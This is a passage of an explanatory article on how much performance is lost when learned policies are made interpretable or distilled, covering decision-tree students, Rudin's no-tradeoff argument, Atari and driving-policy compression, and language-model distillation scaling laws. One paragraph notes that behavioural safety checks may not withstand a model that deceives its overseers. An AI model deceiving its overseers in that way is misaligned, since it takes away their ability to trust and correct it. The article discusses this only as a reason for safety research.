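# The performance cost of making learned policies interpretable or distilling them

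## Interpretability, distillation and how a performance cost is measured

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Many game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models use policies that were learned in training rather than written by a programmer. A language model's policy maps the text so far to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The strongest learned policies are neural networks with thousands to many billions of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about why the network acts as it does from reading the weights.

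Researchers can try to explain a network after it is trained, or they can build and train it under a constraint that makes it readable from the start, which is called interpretability by design. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classifies a model as interpretable by design if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes what the model does. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, usually because the new model takes less computing to run or has a simpler form. Both interpretability by design and distillation can lower the score on the task. The performance cost is how far the score falls, or how much extra computing it takes to keep the score where it was.

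### A pole on a cart

CartPole is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the policy has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. At each time step it receives four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and velocity of the pole. Every step earns one point, and the episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart runs too far to one side, or 200 steps have passed. The total reward over an episode is called the return, and its maximum here is 200.

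Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network of 38,531 weights on this task, and it scored the full 200 in each of 100 test episodes. They then ran this network as a teacher for 750 episodes, collected 148,452 pairs of state and action, and fitted decision trees to the pairs as students. A decision tree compares an input with a threshold at each node, branches left or right depending on the result, and ends at a leaf that gives the action. The smallest tree that matched the teacher had 6 parameters, or three comparisons.

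On this test, the readable policy performs as well as its teacher. But 200 is the maximum score, and every episode starts with the pole nearly upright and the cart nearly still, so the tie doesn't show which policy would cope better with a hard push. Return also differs from fidelity, the share of states in which the student picks the same action as its teacher. Dahlin and colleagues measured fidelity on a grid of states, many of which a competent controller would seldom reach. A student can therefore have low fidelity on such a grid without losing any return, while one that differs from its teacher in only a few important states can drop the pole.

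The six-parameter tree is both small and readable, which makes it easy to treat the two as one property. They come apart quickly. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the same researchers used a teacher of only 1,419 weights. Among its students were soft trees, in which every node weighs all the inputs together and gives a probability of branching. Beyond depth 7 the soft trees had more parameters than the network they imitated. In the other direction, a language model with a tenth of its teacher's weights is cheaper to run and no easier to read. Distillation serves both purposes, and a report of successful distillation says nothing about readability until one knows what form the student took. (Model compression is different again: it shrinks the original network's own weights and keeps its structure.)

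### What stands in for "readable"

Interpretability has no agreed unit, so researchers measure proxies for it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of the word. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. Lipton also insisted that researchers define interpretability before making claims about it, which much of the literature has not done.

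The most common proxy for interpretability is the model class, so that a policy counts as interpretable if it is a tree, a linear formula or a list of rules. Lipton argued that none of these is interpretable in itself, since a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Dahlin and colleagues report a result that illustrates this, though they do not present it that way. Their racing task gives the policy a grey image of 96 by 96 pixels, and trees of depth 16 or more matched the teacher on a single track. Each comparison in such a tree tests the brightness of one of 9,216 pixels, so a path through sixteen of them explains very little about driving.

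Counting nodes or parameters is better, but it still combines two quantities. A full tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 comparisons, yet any one decision uses only ten of them. Lipton therefore split simulatability into the total size of the model and the amount of computation per output. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) later measured these as bytes and running time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its ordinary trees to keep them simulatable. None of these counts measures what the inputs mean. Lipton cites a case in which linear models came close to the accuracy of a recurrent neural network only when they used heavily engineered features, which kept the formula simple by moving the complexity into the data preparation.

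In large language models, researchers look for circuits rather than trying to interpret the whole network. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour, and researchers measure its size by counting the connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. The count depends on how accurately the circuit has to reproduce the behaviour, because greater accuracy requires more connections. It also covers only the behaviours that researchers chose to examine, and even a small circuit may compute something that no one can identify.

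The direct way to measure interpretability is to test people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model's predictions were the same for everyone who had its help, but it used either two inputs or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input version were best at guessing what the model would predict, a measure of simulatability. However, they did not follow the model's good predictions any more closely. People who saw the coefficients were also generally less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Information overload seems to be the reason, since the difference almost vanished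 when a note pointed out the unusual cases.

So a model can pass one human test of interpretability and fail another, which may be the one an overseer cares about. These results come from lay participants and a one-line formula, and could differ for a policy that acts over hundreds of steps. Such studies are also expensive, so most of the literature relies on counting instead.

### Three ways to state a cost

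Suppose a teacher has an average return of 200 and its student 150. The obvious summary is 150/200, or 75 percent. Now suppose that an agent acting at random scores -200. The teacher stands 400 points above random play and the student 350 above it, so the student has kept 350/400, or 87.5 percent, of what the teacher gained by learning. Writing J for average return, the corrected figure is

normalised score = (J(student) - J(random)) / (J(teacher) - J(random)).

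The correction can also lower a student's score. If random play already earns 100, the same student keeps only half of the teacher's advantage. The raw ratio is meaningless when returns are negative. In MountainCar, every step subtracts a point, and the teacher of Dahlin and colleagues averaged about -154. A hypothetical student averaging -170 would be worse, yet -170 divided by -154 is 110 percent. Kohler and colleagues compare policies using scores normalised between a random agent and the expert, and percentages calculated without this step can be misleading. Even a normalised score is relative to the teacher, so a student looks better when its teacher is weak.

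A language model trained from scratch under a constraint may have no teacher to be compared with. The natural comparison is with an ordinary model trained using the same amount of compute. The usual measure is pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and the performance cost is the constrained model's loss minus the ordinary model's. Alternatively, one can hold performance fixed and find the compute multiplier, how many times more compute the constrained model needs to reach the same loss.

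These two figures can give very different impressions of the same pair of models. In an invented example, an ordinary model reaches a loss of 3.0 with one unit of compute and improves by 0.1 with every doubling, so four units bring it to 2.8. The constrained model needs four units to reach 3.0. At equal compute, its loss is 0.2 higher, or about 7 percent. At equal performance, it needs four times the compute. The first figure may seem tolerable, but the second would worry a developer with a billion-dollar training budget. The flatter the curve of loss against compute, the larger the multiplier for a given difference in loss.

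A compute multiplier should also be labeled as applying to training or to running the finished model, because a constraint may increase one without changing the other. In distillation, training the student can appear to take very little compute if the accounts omit the teacher's training. A multiplier measured at one scale may not hold at another.

### The limit of the class and the failure of training

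None of these measures explains why a student falls short. Call the set of all policies that satisfy the constraint the class, for example all decision trees with at most seven comparisons. The gap then splits in two:

J(teacher) - J(student) = [J(teacher) - J(best policy in the class)] + [J(best policy in the class) - J(student found)].

The first bracket is the limit of the class, the points lost even with a perfect search. The second is the failure of training, the points lost because the search did not find the best policy in the class. Suppose again that the teacher scores 200 and the student 150, and that the best tree of the permitted size would score 180. Of the 50 missing points, 20 are due to the limit of the class, and only a larger or different kind of tree could recover them. The other 30 are due to the failure of training, and a better algorithm could recover them with no loss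 of readability. If the best tree scored 210, which can happen when the teacher is imperfect, the limit of the class would be -10 and the failure of training 60. The constraint would then have a negative performance cost, but poor training would hide it.

In most tasks nobody knows the score of the best policy in the class. That policy scores at least as well as the student, which belongs to the same class, so the measured gap between teacher and student is an upper bound on the loss caused by restricting policies to the class. If a readable student matches its teacher, the restriction causes no loss on that test. A large gap is weaker evidence that the restriction causes a loss, because it may only be the result of a poor search within the class.

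Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, measured the two parts separately on problems small enough to list every state. Their method gives a solver one variable for each state and action, which records how often the policy takes that action in that state. The solver maximises the total reward while following the rules of the environment and keeping each frequency at zero unless a tree of the permitted size picks that action in that state. With enough time, the solver returns the best tree and a proof that no better one exists. On a four-by-four grid world with random slips, it proved that no tree of depth 2 could beat a return of 0.37, with later rewards counting for slightly less.

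Trees with seven comparisons came close to the best unrestricted policy in 8 of the 13 environments. VIPER, an algorithm that builds trees by imitating a teacher, did significantly worse when tree size was limited. Where a seven-comparison tree can nearly match the best policy, any larger performance gap in a student trained by imitation is almost entirely due to a failure of training.

Vos and Verwer trace the failure to imitation itself. A strong teacher's policy may be too intricate for a small tree, and the student uses some of its few comparisons to copy behaviour in states it will never reach when acting on its own. For example, a teacher might follow a short, winding path between hazards when a longer, straight corridor would also work. A small tree could describe the corridor in two comparisons, but imitation trains it on the winding path, which it learns badly. The remedy is to optimise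 the tree directly for return. However, the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so computing the exact split is infeasible for Atari games, let alone for language.

### Whether readability has to cost anything

The belief that accuracy and interpretability trade off has some mathematical and historical support. The best policy in a restricted class cannot outperform the best policy overall, so the performance cost due to the class's limits is never negative when measured against a perfect teacher. Gao and colleagues recall that models built to be transparent long lacked the capacity for complex language tasks, although they argue that recent designs have reduced the conflict. People often picture the trade-off as a frontier, the set of models for which neither performance nor interpretability can improve without making the other worse.

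The cost can be zero. In the best-known reply to the belief in a trade-off, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models must perform worse. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past arrests, where she found little difference between complex and simple methods after sensible preparation. One of her cases is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates. In a project on failures of the New York electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, but researchers found faults in the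 data because they could read the models, and fixing those faults led to significant improvements.

Rudin also attacked the evidence for the trade-off. A much-copied chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, plots learning methods along a falling curve of accuracy against explainability, and she points out that no data went into it. She asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. In the terms above, such a comparison charges the failure of training to the class. Her own preference is to search for the model that minimises

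(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model),

where λ is an explicit price. At λ = 0.01, the search accepts one more rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error.

Rudin argues that good simple models should exist because finite data usually admit a large set of models with nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She more or less concedes that this is a plausibility argument, and she acknowledges that finding the simple model can take hard computation and expert labour. An interpretable model with no loss of accuracy may therefore still take extra work to build. A larger reservation is that most of her cases are single predictions from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. A policy that works from pixels or raw text has no such columns, and the features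 are a large part of what the network has to learn.

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) extend the argument to policies for one family of problems. An agent moves one unit at a time through a d-dimensional maze with k obstacles, each a box with its sides parallel to the axes, and has to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. The paper proves that there is always an optimal policy that is a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2^d). In two or three dimensions, this depth grows at most logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

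The proof is easiest to follow in the plane:

1. Extend every edge of every obstacle into a full line, and add the two lines that pass through the goal. The lines cut the plane into rectangles, each either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Many shortest routes usually tie, and at least one of them runs from one crossing of lines to the next. The number of crossings is on the order of k², so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the distance from each to the goal.
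3. The tree locates the agent's rectangle by binary search over the lines, which takes on the order of log k comparisons.
4. It then compares the rectangle's corners, at most four. For each it adds the distance from agent to corner to the stored distance from corner to goal, and it picks the smallest sum.

The second step is Rudin's general argument in miniature: among many equally good policies, one has a simple description.

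The theorem's significance for interpretability depends on whether depth is the right measure of it. With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 lines in each direction, so about 16 comparisons find the rectangle and 3 more choose the corner. But the tree needs branches for some 40,000 rectangles. By Lipton's division, the policy is easy to simulate by hand for one decision but too large to read in full. The comparisons between corners also use linear formulas instead of single thresholds. Kohler and colleagues object on similar grounds that the work does not show such trees to be interpretable.

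The result also assumes that the map is known in advance and that each move either succeeds or, with a fixed probability, leaves the agent where it was. The term 2^d exceeds a thousand at ten dimensions, which rules out most robots with many joints. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise and other settings as open questions, and they say it is unknown how much performance is lost by using interpretable policies for Go, chess and Atari.

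The performance cost matters to safety researchers because it affects whether developers will adopt interpretable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warns that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to a model that deceives its overseers. A model with readable internals might help. But developers compete on capability and spend heavily on compute, so they are less likely to adopt a safeguard that lowers performance or multiplies the training bill, particularly if their rivals do without it. Rudin also observes that many researchers who expect a trade-off never try to build a readable model. A low cost doesn't guarantee adoption either. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS is free and about as accurate, but by her account it has not slowed the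 courts' move towards proprietary scores.

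## Atari agents copied into smaller networks

The simplest constraint on a policy is a limit on its size. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015), from Google DeepMind, introduced the standard way to meet that limit, which is to train a smaller network to imitate a teacher. The teachers were deep Q-networks (DQN), agents that had learned many Atari 2600 games from only the screen image and the score.

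A DQN takes in the last four screen images and puts out one number for each joystick action, of which there are up to 18. This number, the Q-value, estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Copying it goes as follows:

1. Train a DQN on one game, then freeze it.
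2. Let it play, with 5 percent of its moves chosen at random so that it meets a wider range of situations. Store every observation together with the Q-values of all the actions.
3. After each hour of play, update the student 10,000 times on small random batches from the last ten hours, each time moving its outputs closer to the stored ones.
4. Stop after 500 hours of play, less than half of what the teacher needed for its own training.

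The student network is trained by supervised learning, using only states that its teacher reached. It does not play the game or receive rewards during training.

### Which outputs to copy

Rusu and colleagues compared three losses, which measure how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. The first, the squared difference between the two sets of Q-values, performed badly. Suppose the teacher's Q-values are 10.05 for left and 10.00 for right, and the student's are 10.01 and 10.03. The squared error is only 0.0025, yet the student would go right instead of left. A student with Q-values of 12.05 and 12.00 would have an error of 8 but choose the same action as the teacher. Such near-ties are common in Atari games, because a single move lasting a fraction of a second seldom changes the total reward by much.

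The second loss keeps only the teacher's best action and trains the student to give it a high probability. This preserves the teacher's top choice but treats it as certain even when another action scored almost as well, so the student also learns preferences that arose by chance in the teacher's training.

The third loss first turns the teacher's Q-values into probabilities p by dividing them by a temperature of 0.01 and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides by the sum. It then compares them with the student's probabilities s, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

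loss = sum over actions of p × ln(p / s).

At a temperature of 1, the teacher's preference for left in the example would become a split of 51 to 49 percent. At 0.01, left gets 99.3 percent. At this lower temperature, a gap of only 0.005 would give a split of 62 to 38, so the student's training targets distinguish clear preferences from ties.

On Breakout, the student trained on squared error scored 33.9 percent of its teacher's score, the one trained on best actions 77.6 percent and the one trained on KL divergence 94.7 percent. KL was also the best of the three on the other games tested, Freeway, Pong and Q\*bert. All these students had the same architecture as the teacher, so they could represent its policy exactly. The squared-error student's two-thirds drop in score on Breakout was therefore due entirely to training.

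### Ten games and three sizes

For the compression test, Rusu and colleagues shrank the student's layers. The teacher had about 1.69 million parameters, and the students had 428,000 (25 percent), 113,000 (7 percent) and 62,000 (4 percent). Each test game began from a position taken from a human expert's play, which prevents an agent from scoring well by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. The table gives scores as percentages of the teacher's for five of the ten games. The last column gives them for a single network that learned all ten games at once.

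| Game | 25% size | 7% size | 4% size | Ten-game network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 87.1 | 85.3 | 75.2 | 55.2 |
| Breakout | 105.6 | 98.1 | 78.6 | 71.1 |
| Enduro | 142.5 | 141.3 | 117.1 | 128.9 |
| Seaquest | 142.7 | 163.5 | 137.4 | 154.7 |
| Space Invaders | 78.6 | 49.4 | 20.9 | 31.8 |
| Average of all ten | 108.3 | 101.7 | 83.9 | 89.3 |

On average, the quarter-size students beat their teachers, the 7 percent students matched them, and the smallest, at 4 percent, lost about a sixth of the score. The average is a geometric mean, so doubling the score on one game cancels halving it on another. Most of the smallest students' average loss comes from Space Invaders, where the student scored only 20.9 percent as much as its teacher. The smallest students beat their teachers on four games, and without Space Invaders they would average 98 percent. These percentages are ratios of raw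 scores, and because random play earns some points in Space Invaders, the student's normalised score there is even lower.

The ten-game network has 6.8 million parameters, four times as many as one teacher but 40 percent as many as ten teachers combined. In preliminary runs, ordinary DQN training on all ten games did no better than chance on most of them. With three games, joint DQN training reached 83.5 percent of the single-game agents' scores, while distillation reached 116.9 percent. Rusu and colleagues attribute joint training's weaker results to interference between the games and their different reward scales, both of which are worse problems when a network has to learn values than when it copies finished policies.

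The steady fall in Space Invaders scores as the student shrinks may be partly due to how the students were trained, not just their size. In *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and Fazli (2019) trained the student at the same time as the teacher and on the same stored play, and added the DQN's own reward-based loss to the KL divergence. A student with the 62,000-parameter layout reached 94 percent of its teacher's best score on Space Invaders. But they trained for much less time than Rusu and colleagues, call the comparison only a rough reference and report no absolute scores, so their teacher may have been weaker. Some of their percentages are also hard to interpret. One Q\*bert student averaged 321 percent of its teacher's score over the last ten evaluations although its best score was 77 percent of the teacher's best, which can only happen if the teacher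 was at times playing far below its peak. On Beamrider, the smallest student reached only 48 percent by best score, or 60 percent with a reversed form of the KL divergence. Training explains some of the gap in the smallest networks, but how much is unclear.

### Students that beat their teachers

A student trained only to imitate its teacher can outscore it, because the teacher is not the best possible policy. On Q\*bert, the DQN teacher scored about 4,590 and its same-size student scored 7,113, or 155 percent of the teacher's score. A later algorithm trained a network of the same architecture to score about 28,400. On Pong and Freeway, where the DQN was already close to the maximum score, the students roughly matched it.

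Rusu and colleagues regard distillation as a form of regularisation, meaning that it discourages a network from fitting noise. This could explain how a student outscores the DQN it copies. A DQN's policy changes sharply during training, and the finished network still has errors in its Q-values. The student may average out some of these errors because it fits fixed targets over hundreds of hours of play. In a further experiment, a student that kept copying the best DQN so far had much steadier scores than the DQN it was following. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a theorem that is consistent with this explanation. If the environment and the policies are smooth enough, the gap between a student's return and the optimal return has a bound that depends on how far the student is from the optimal policy in the states that the optimal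 policy visits. The bound doesn't depend on the teacher, so a student whose errors happen to move it towards the optimal policy can gain return while copying its teacher less closely.

The students' smaller size doesn't seem to explain why they outperform the teacher. On the four games for which Rusu and colleagues report both sizes, same-size students average 111 percent of the teacher's score and quarter-size students average 109 percent. Later work with larger students, described below, suggests the same.

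### Capacity and the search for a policy

A distilled network with 113,000 parameters can play as well as a DQN with 1.69 million, but earlier DQN research had found that smaller networks trained directly on the games scored considerably lower. Rusu and colleagues speculate that the extra capacity helps more in finding a good policy than in representing it, though they did not test this. In their account, a network trained on the games has to represent a succession of policies, each a little better than the last. When the agent finds a rare high-scoring line of play, the network must also quickly revise its estimates for that line, which a small network is slow to do. A student only has to represent the final policy.

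In *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*, Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues at Ericsson (2025) later ran a clean version of the test on a different problem. They trained a DQN to choose among 28 settings for how densely a mobile network packs data into each transmission. A setting too dense for the current signal loses the packet. The teacher had 105,000 parameters and the smallest student had 3,500. After training on about 20 million of the teacher's decisions, this student came within 1 percent of the teacher's throughput in three simulated scenarios that were not used to train either network. The same small network trained directly by reinforcement learning fell short of the teacher by roughly 10, 12 and 25 percent. It had settled on a few of the 28 settings and hardly ever tried the densest ones.

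Throughput makes both small networks look better than they are, because even a mediocre controller delivers most of the data. The teacher's average gain over the conventional algorithm was 12 percent. If the gain is similar in all three scenarios, the worst student result loses about a twentieth of it, while the directly trained network loses all or nearly all of it. In the terms of the previous section, the loss from the limit of the class is close to zero here, and the loss from the failure of training is large.

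A larger network sometimes needs a teacher to outperform a smaller one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports this for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a system trained to pick up new tasks quickly. The larger version did worse than the smaller one when both learned without a teacher, and did better only when a 23-million-parameter teacher guided the early part of its training.

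### Stronger teachers

DQN is an old and fairly weak algorithm, so "no loss" relative to it may not mean much. Green, Vineyard and Koç (2019), in *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization*, repeated the Atari experiment with teachers trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer method that improves a policy in small, restricted steps. They first trained PPO agents directly on the games, without a teacher. Agents at full size, 25 percent and 7 percent scored 169, 150 and 141 percent of DQN's score. These results compare PPO with DQN and don't measure the effect of distillation.

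The distilled students appear separately. As a percentage of the full-size PPO agent, the averages over ten games are:

| Student size | Trained directly | Distilled | Distilled, then trained on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| 7% | 84 | 85 | 89 |

Compression that didn't lower scores with a DQN teacher therefore lowers them by 6 and 15 percent with a better teacher. The 7 percent student still scored 144 percent of DQN, which suggests that the small networks of 2015 matched their teacher while scoring well below what networks of their size could reach. Both conclusions are tentative because Green and colleagues took the DQN scores from the earlier paper, which used human starting positions, and don't describe using such positions themselves. They also evaluated each agent on as few as four episodes of some games.

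Distilling beats direct training by 6 points at quarter size and only 1 point at 7 percent, much less than the Ericsson result would suggest. The benefit also varies widely by game. On Q\*bert, the quarter-size network scored 11,646 when trained directly and 28,554 when distilled, slightly above its teacher. On Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 4,544 when trained directly, well above the teacher's 3,410, but only 3,413 when distilled. Imitation helped where the small network had failed to find a good policy itself, but it also kept the network near the teacher's score when the teacher was mediocre. Further training on the game can overcome this limit. The Ms. Pac-Man student reached 5,041 after a short distillation and 20 million steps of play, about a quarter of what direct training used.

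Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, merges the two stages. The student plays the game itself and maximises

(PPO objective, computed from its own rewards) − λ × (KL divergence from the teacher),

where λ sets how strongly the teacher pulls. He compared this with plain imitation on states visited by the teacher and with plain imitation on states visited by the student, an idea that returns with decision trees. He repeated every run with five random seeds. On 11 Atari games, students a quarter of the teacher's size kept 86 percent of its score when they learned from the teacher's states, 94 percent from their own and 97 percent with rewards added. The 97 percent has a confidence interval from 94 to 101, so the loss may be zero. These Atari figures do correct for random play. His teachers were not especially strong, though: 7 of the 11 scored below the human reference.

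Students the same size as the teacher reached 108 percent of its performance when trained with rewards, and students seven times larger reached 110 percent. The larger students reached 107 percent just by imitating the teacher on the teacher's states. Relearning a policy in a fresh network can therefore improve it, and extra capacity adds to the improvement. Spigler compared his method with PPO alone only for the larger networks, so his results don't show how well the small ones would have done without a teacher.

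He also tested four games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels so that agents can't rely on memory. Quarter-size students kept 93 percent of the teacher's score on unseen levels, but in one game, Miner, the student scored 1.49 against the teacher's 4.57. The 93 percent is an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results before averaging. Each game had five seeds, so the lowest quarter of the 20 runs is five runs, the same as the number of Miner runs, and the average probably excludes Miner.

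### Small controllers that fail in use

Such omissions are more serious in a robot or vehicle, where losing one skill can matter more than average performance. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, cut a simulated driving policy from 73,986 parameters to 6,210 by deleting hidden units. The smaller network failed all five driving tasks. They then distilled the original into it twice, changing only the states on which the student practised. With states from the hardest task, which combines pedestrians with a stop sign, the student recovered the two tasks with stop signs but failed the three simpler ones. It recovered all five when it practised on states from every task. A student can evidently lose lane-following because its practice data contained too little of it, even when the network has enough capacity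 for all the tasks.

The recovered network was less robust than the original. When the researchers rounded its weights to 8-bit integers, a routine step before installing a network on cheap hardware, it stopped correctly at the stop line but never drove off again. A version trained to expect the rounding drove through the line instead. The full-size network kept all five skills after the same rounding, so some of the damage from compression appeared only after a later change. Similarity of actions was not a reliable measure of these failures either, because the car that ran the stop line scored better on it than the one that stayed stopped. Each pass or fail judgment comes from eight episodes in one simulator, but the researchers fixed the pass marks in advance.

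*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) describes a more extreme case in a much larger robot policy. The student kept 86 percent of its teacher's 202.5 million parameters and showed nothing unusual when tested on recorded data, but it failed completely when controlling the robot. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing layers from that of distillation.

Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026), in *Faynt*, distilled a 75-million-parameter player of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee into a 10-million-parameter one. The small model won 69.7 percent of its games in a benchmark where the large one won 45.4 percent, but these figures don't compare the student with its teacher. The large model in the benchmark had only its initial training on human matches, while the teacher had also been trained on the play of high-ranked winners. The small model had this extra training as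 well as distillation.

### What 62,000 parameters look like

The smallest Atari student network trained by Rusu and colleagues is tiny by current standards, but people still can't interpret it. Its first layer applies 16 filters of 256 weights each at 400 positions on the screen, which takes 1.6 million multiplications per move. A person doing one multiplication per second nonstop would need 19 days to finish that layer. Two more layers of filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units follow before the network chooses a move, and none of the intermediate numbers has an agreed meaning. Rusu and colleagues claimed that their students were smaller and more efficient, but did not claim that they were interpretable.

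## Language models copied into smaller language models

A student model that plays Atari games learns its teacher's preferences among at most 18 joystick actions, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and one answer can take thousands of steps. Developers copy language models into smaller ones in three main ways.

The first method is to match token probabilities. The developer runs the teacher over ordinary text and trains the student to give every possible next token the same probability as the teacher does, using the KL divergence that Rusu and colleagues applied to joystick actions. If the text reads "the cat sat on the mat", ordinary training only rewards the student for predicting "mat". A teacher might give "mat" a probability of 50 percent, "floor" 20 percent and "sofa" 10 percent, so the student gets much more information from the same word.

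The second method is fine-tuning, which trains an already trained student further on answers that the teacher wrote. Developers usually discard the wrong answers and train the student to predict the rest token by token. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026), this method dominates for reasoning models because companies often withhold their models' probabilities and different model families divide text into different tokens.

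In the third, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the first method using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. They fitted a formula for the student's pretraining loss to 697 runs:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

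- L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's.
- N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens in its distillation data.
- L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens.
- A, B, α, β and γ determine how fast the student approaches its teacher as N and D grow.
- c₀ and c₁ determine how strongly the remaining gap depends on the teacher's loss. d₁ sets the ratio of L_T to L₀ around which that dependence changes, and f₁ sets how abruptly it changes.

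The square bracket, with its negative exponent, gives a factor between 0 and 1. When the teacher is no better a learner than the student, the factor is small and the student's loss ends up close to the teacher's. The factor approaches 1 when the teacher is much stronger. The formula omits the teacher's size and training data because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

The fitted coefficients imply that a student of 198 million parameters would reach a loss of about 2.79 by ordinary training on 4 billion tokens. A teacher with a loss of 2.4, about what ordinary training gives a billion-parameter model, would lower the student's loss to 2.64, and a teacher with a loss of 2.0 would lower it to 2.54. The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1 percent, so these gains are larger than its error. Its second term is always positive, so it can't describe the students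 in some runs that reached a lower loss than their teachers.

Whether distillation beats ordinary training at equal compute depends on who pays for the teacher. Training on one token costs about three forward passes through the student, where a forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Distillation adds a forward pass through the teacher, so a teacher three times the student's size roughly doubles the cost per token. Training the teacher is a further cost. Busbridge and colleagues compared several ways of counting these costs:

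- If the teacher is free, distillation gives a lower loss up to a certain amount of student compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that point ordinary training does as well or better.
- If the developer has to train a teacher for the sake of one student, ordinary training always gives the lower loss.
- If the teacher already exists, or will serve users or many students, distillation can be the cheaper route.

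With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the best model that a network of a given size can represent, while distillation finds it only with an ideally chosen teacher.

Pretraining loss may understate the benefit of distillation. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), distilling from a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher made perplexity, a rescaled form of loss, 0.3 percent worse on text like the training data but 1.6 percent better on other, high-quality text. Across all the teachers tested, the largest improvements were 4.3 percent on text like the training data and 8.9 percent on the other text.

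### The capacity gap

A better teacher can produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. In the example above, a teacher with a loss of 1.6 would produce a student with a loss of 2.61, worse than the 2.54 the student reaches with a teacher at 2.0. The figure for the stronger teacher is an extrapolation, since even a 12.6-billion-parameter model would need far more data than usual to approach a loss of 1.6. But Busbridge and colleagues also saw the effect in their experiments. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose as the teacher improved, until the student could no longer benefit. They attribute this to a difference in learning ability, which depends on training as well as size.

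The evidence is less clear for students that learn from written reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported that small students tend to learn better from small teachers and large students from large ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the experiment with its public data and added a baseline, the student's score before distillation. Distillation had lowered that score in most configurations, so the original comparison had mostly ranked teachers by how much they lowered it.

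They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Distillation from teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters consistently helped on 11 of these, and 8 of the 11 showed some sign of a capacity gap. With a different pair of teachers, one writing short reasoning and the other long, only 2 of 10 tasks did. When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, largely because it supplied more correct answers to learn from. The eight cases are weak evidence for a gap because they come from single runs on small test sets, and repeated runs on four representative tasks found no gap that held across random seeds. For reasoning, distilling a student that doesn't need it is probably a bigger risk than choosing too strong a teacher.

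### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known students of this kind come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, largely by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. R1 writes out a long chain of thought before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning to train these students.

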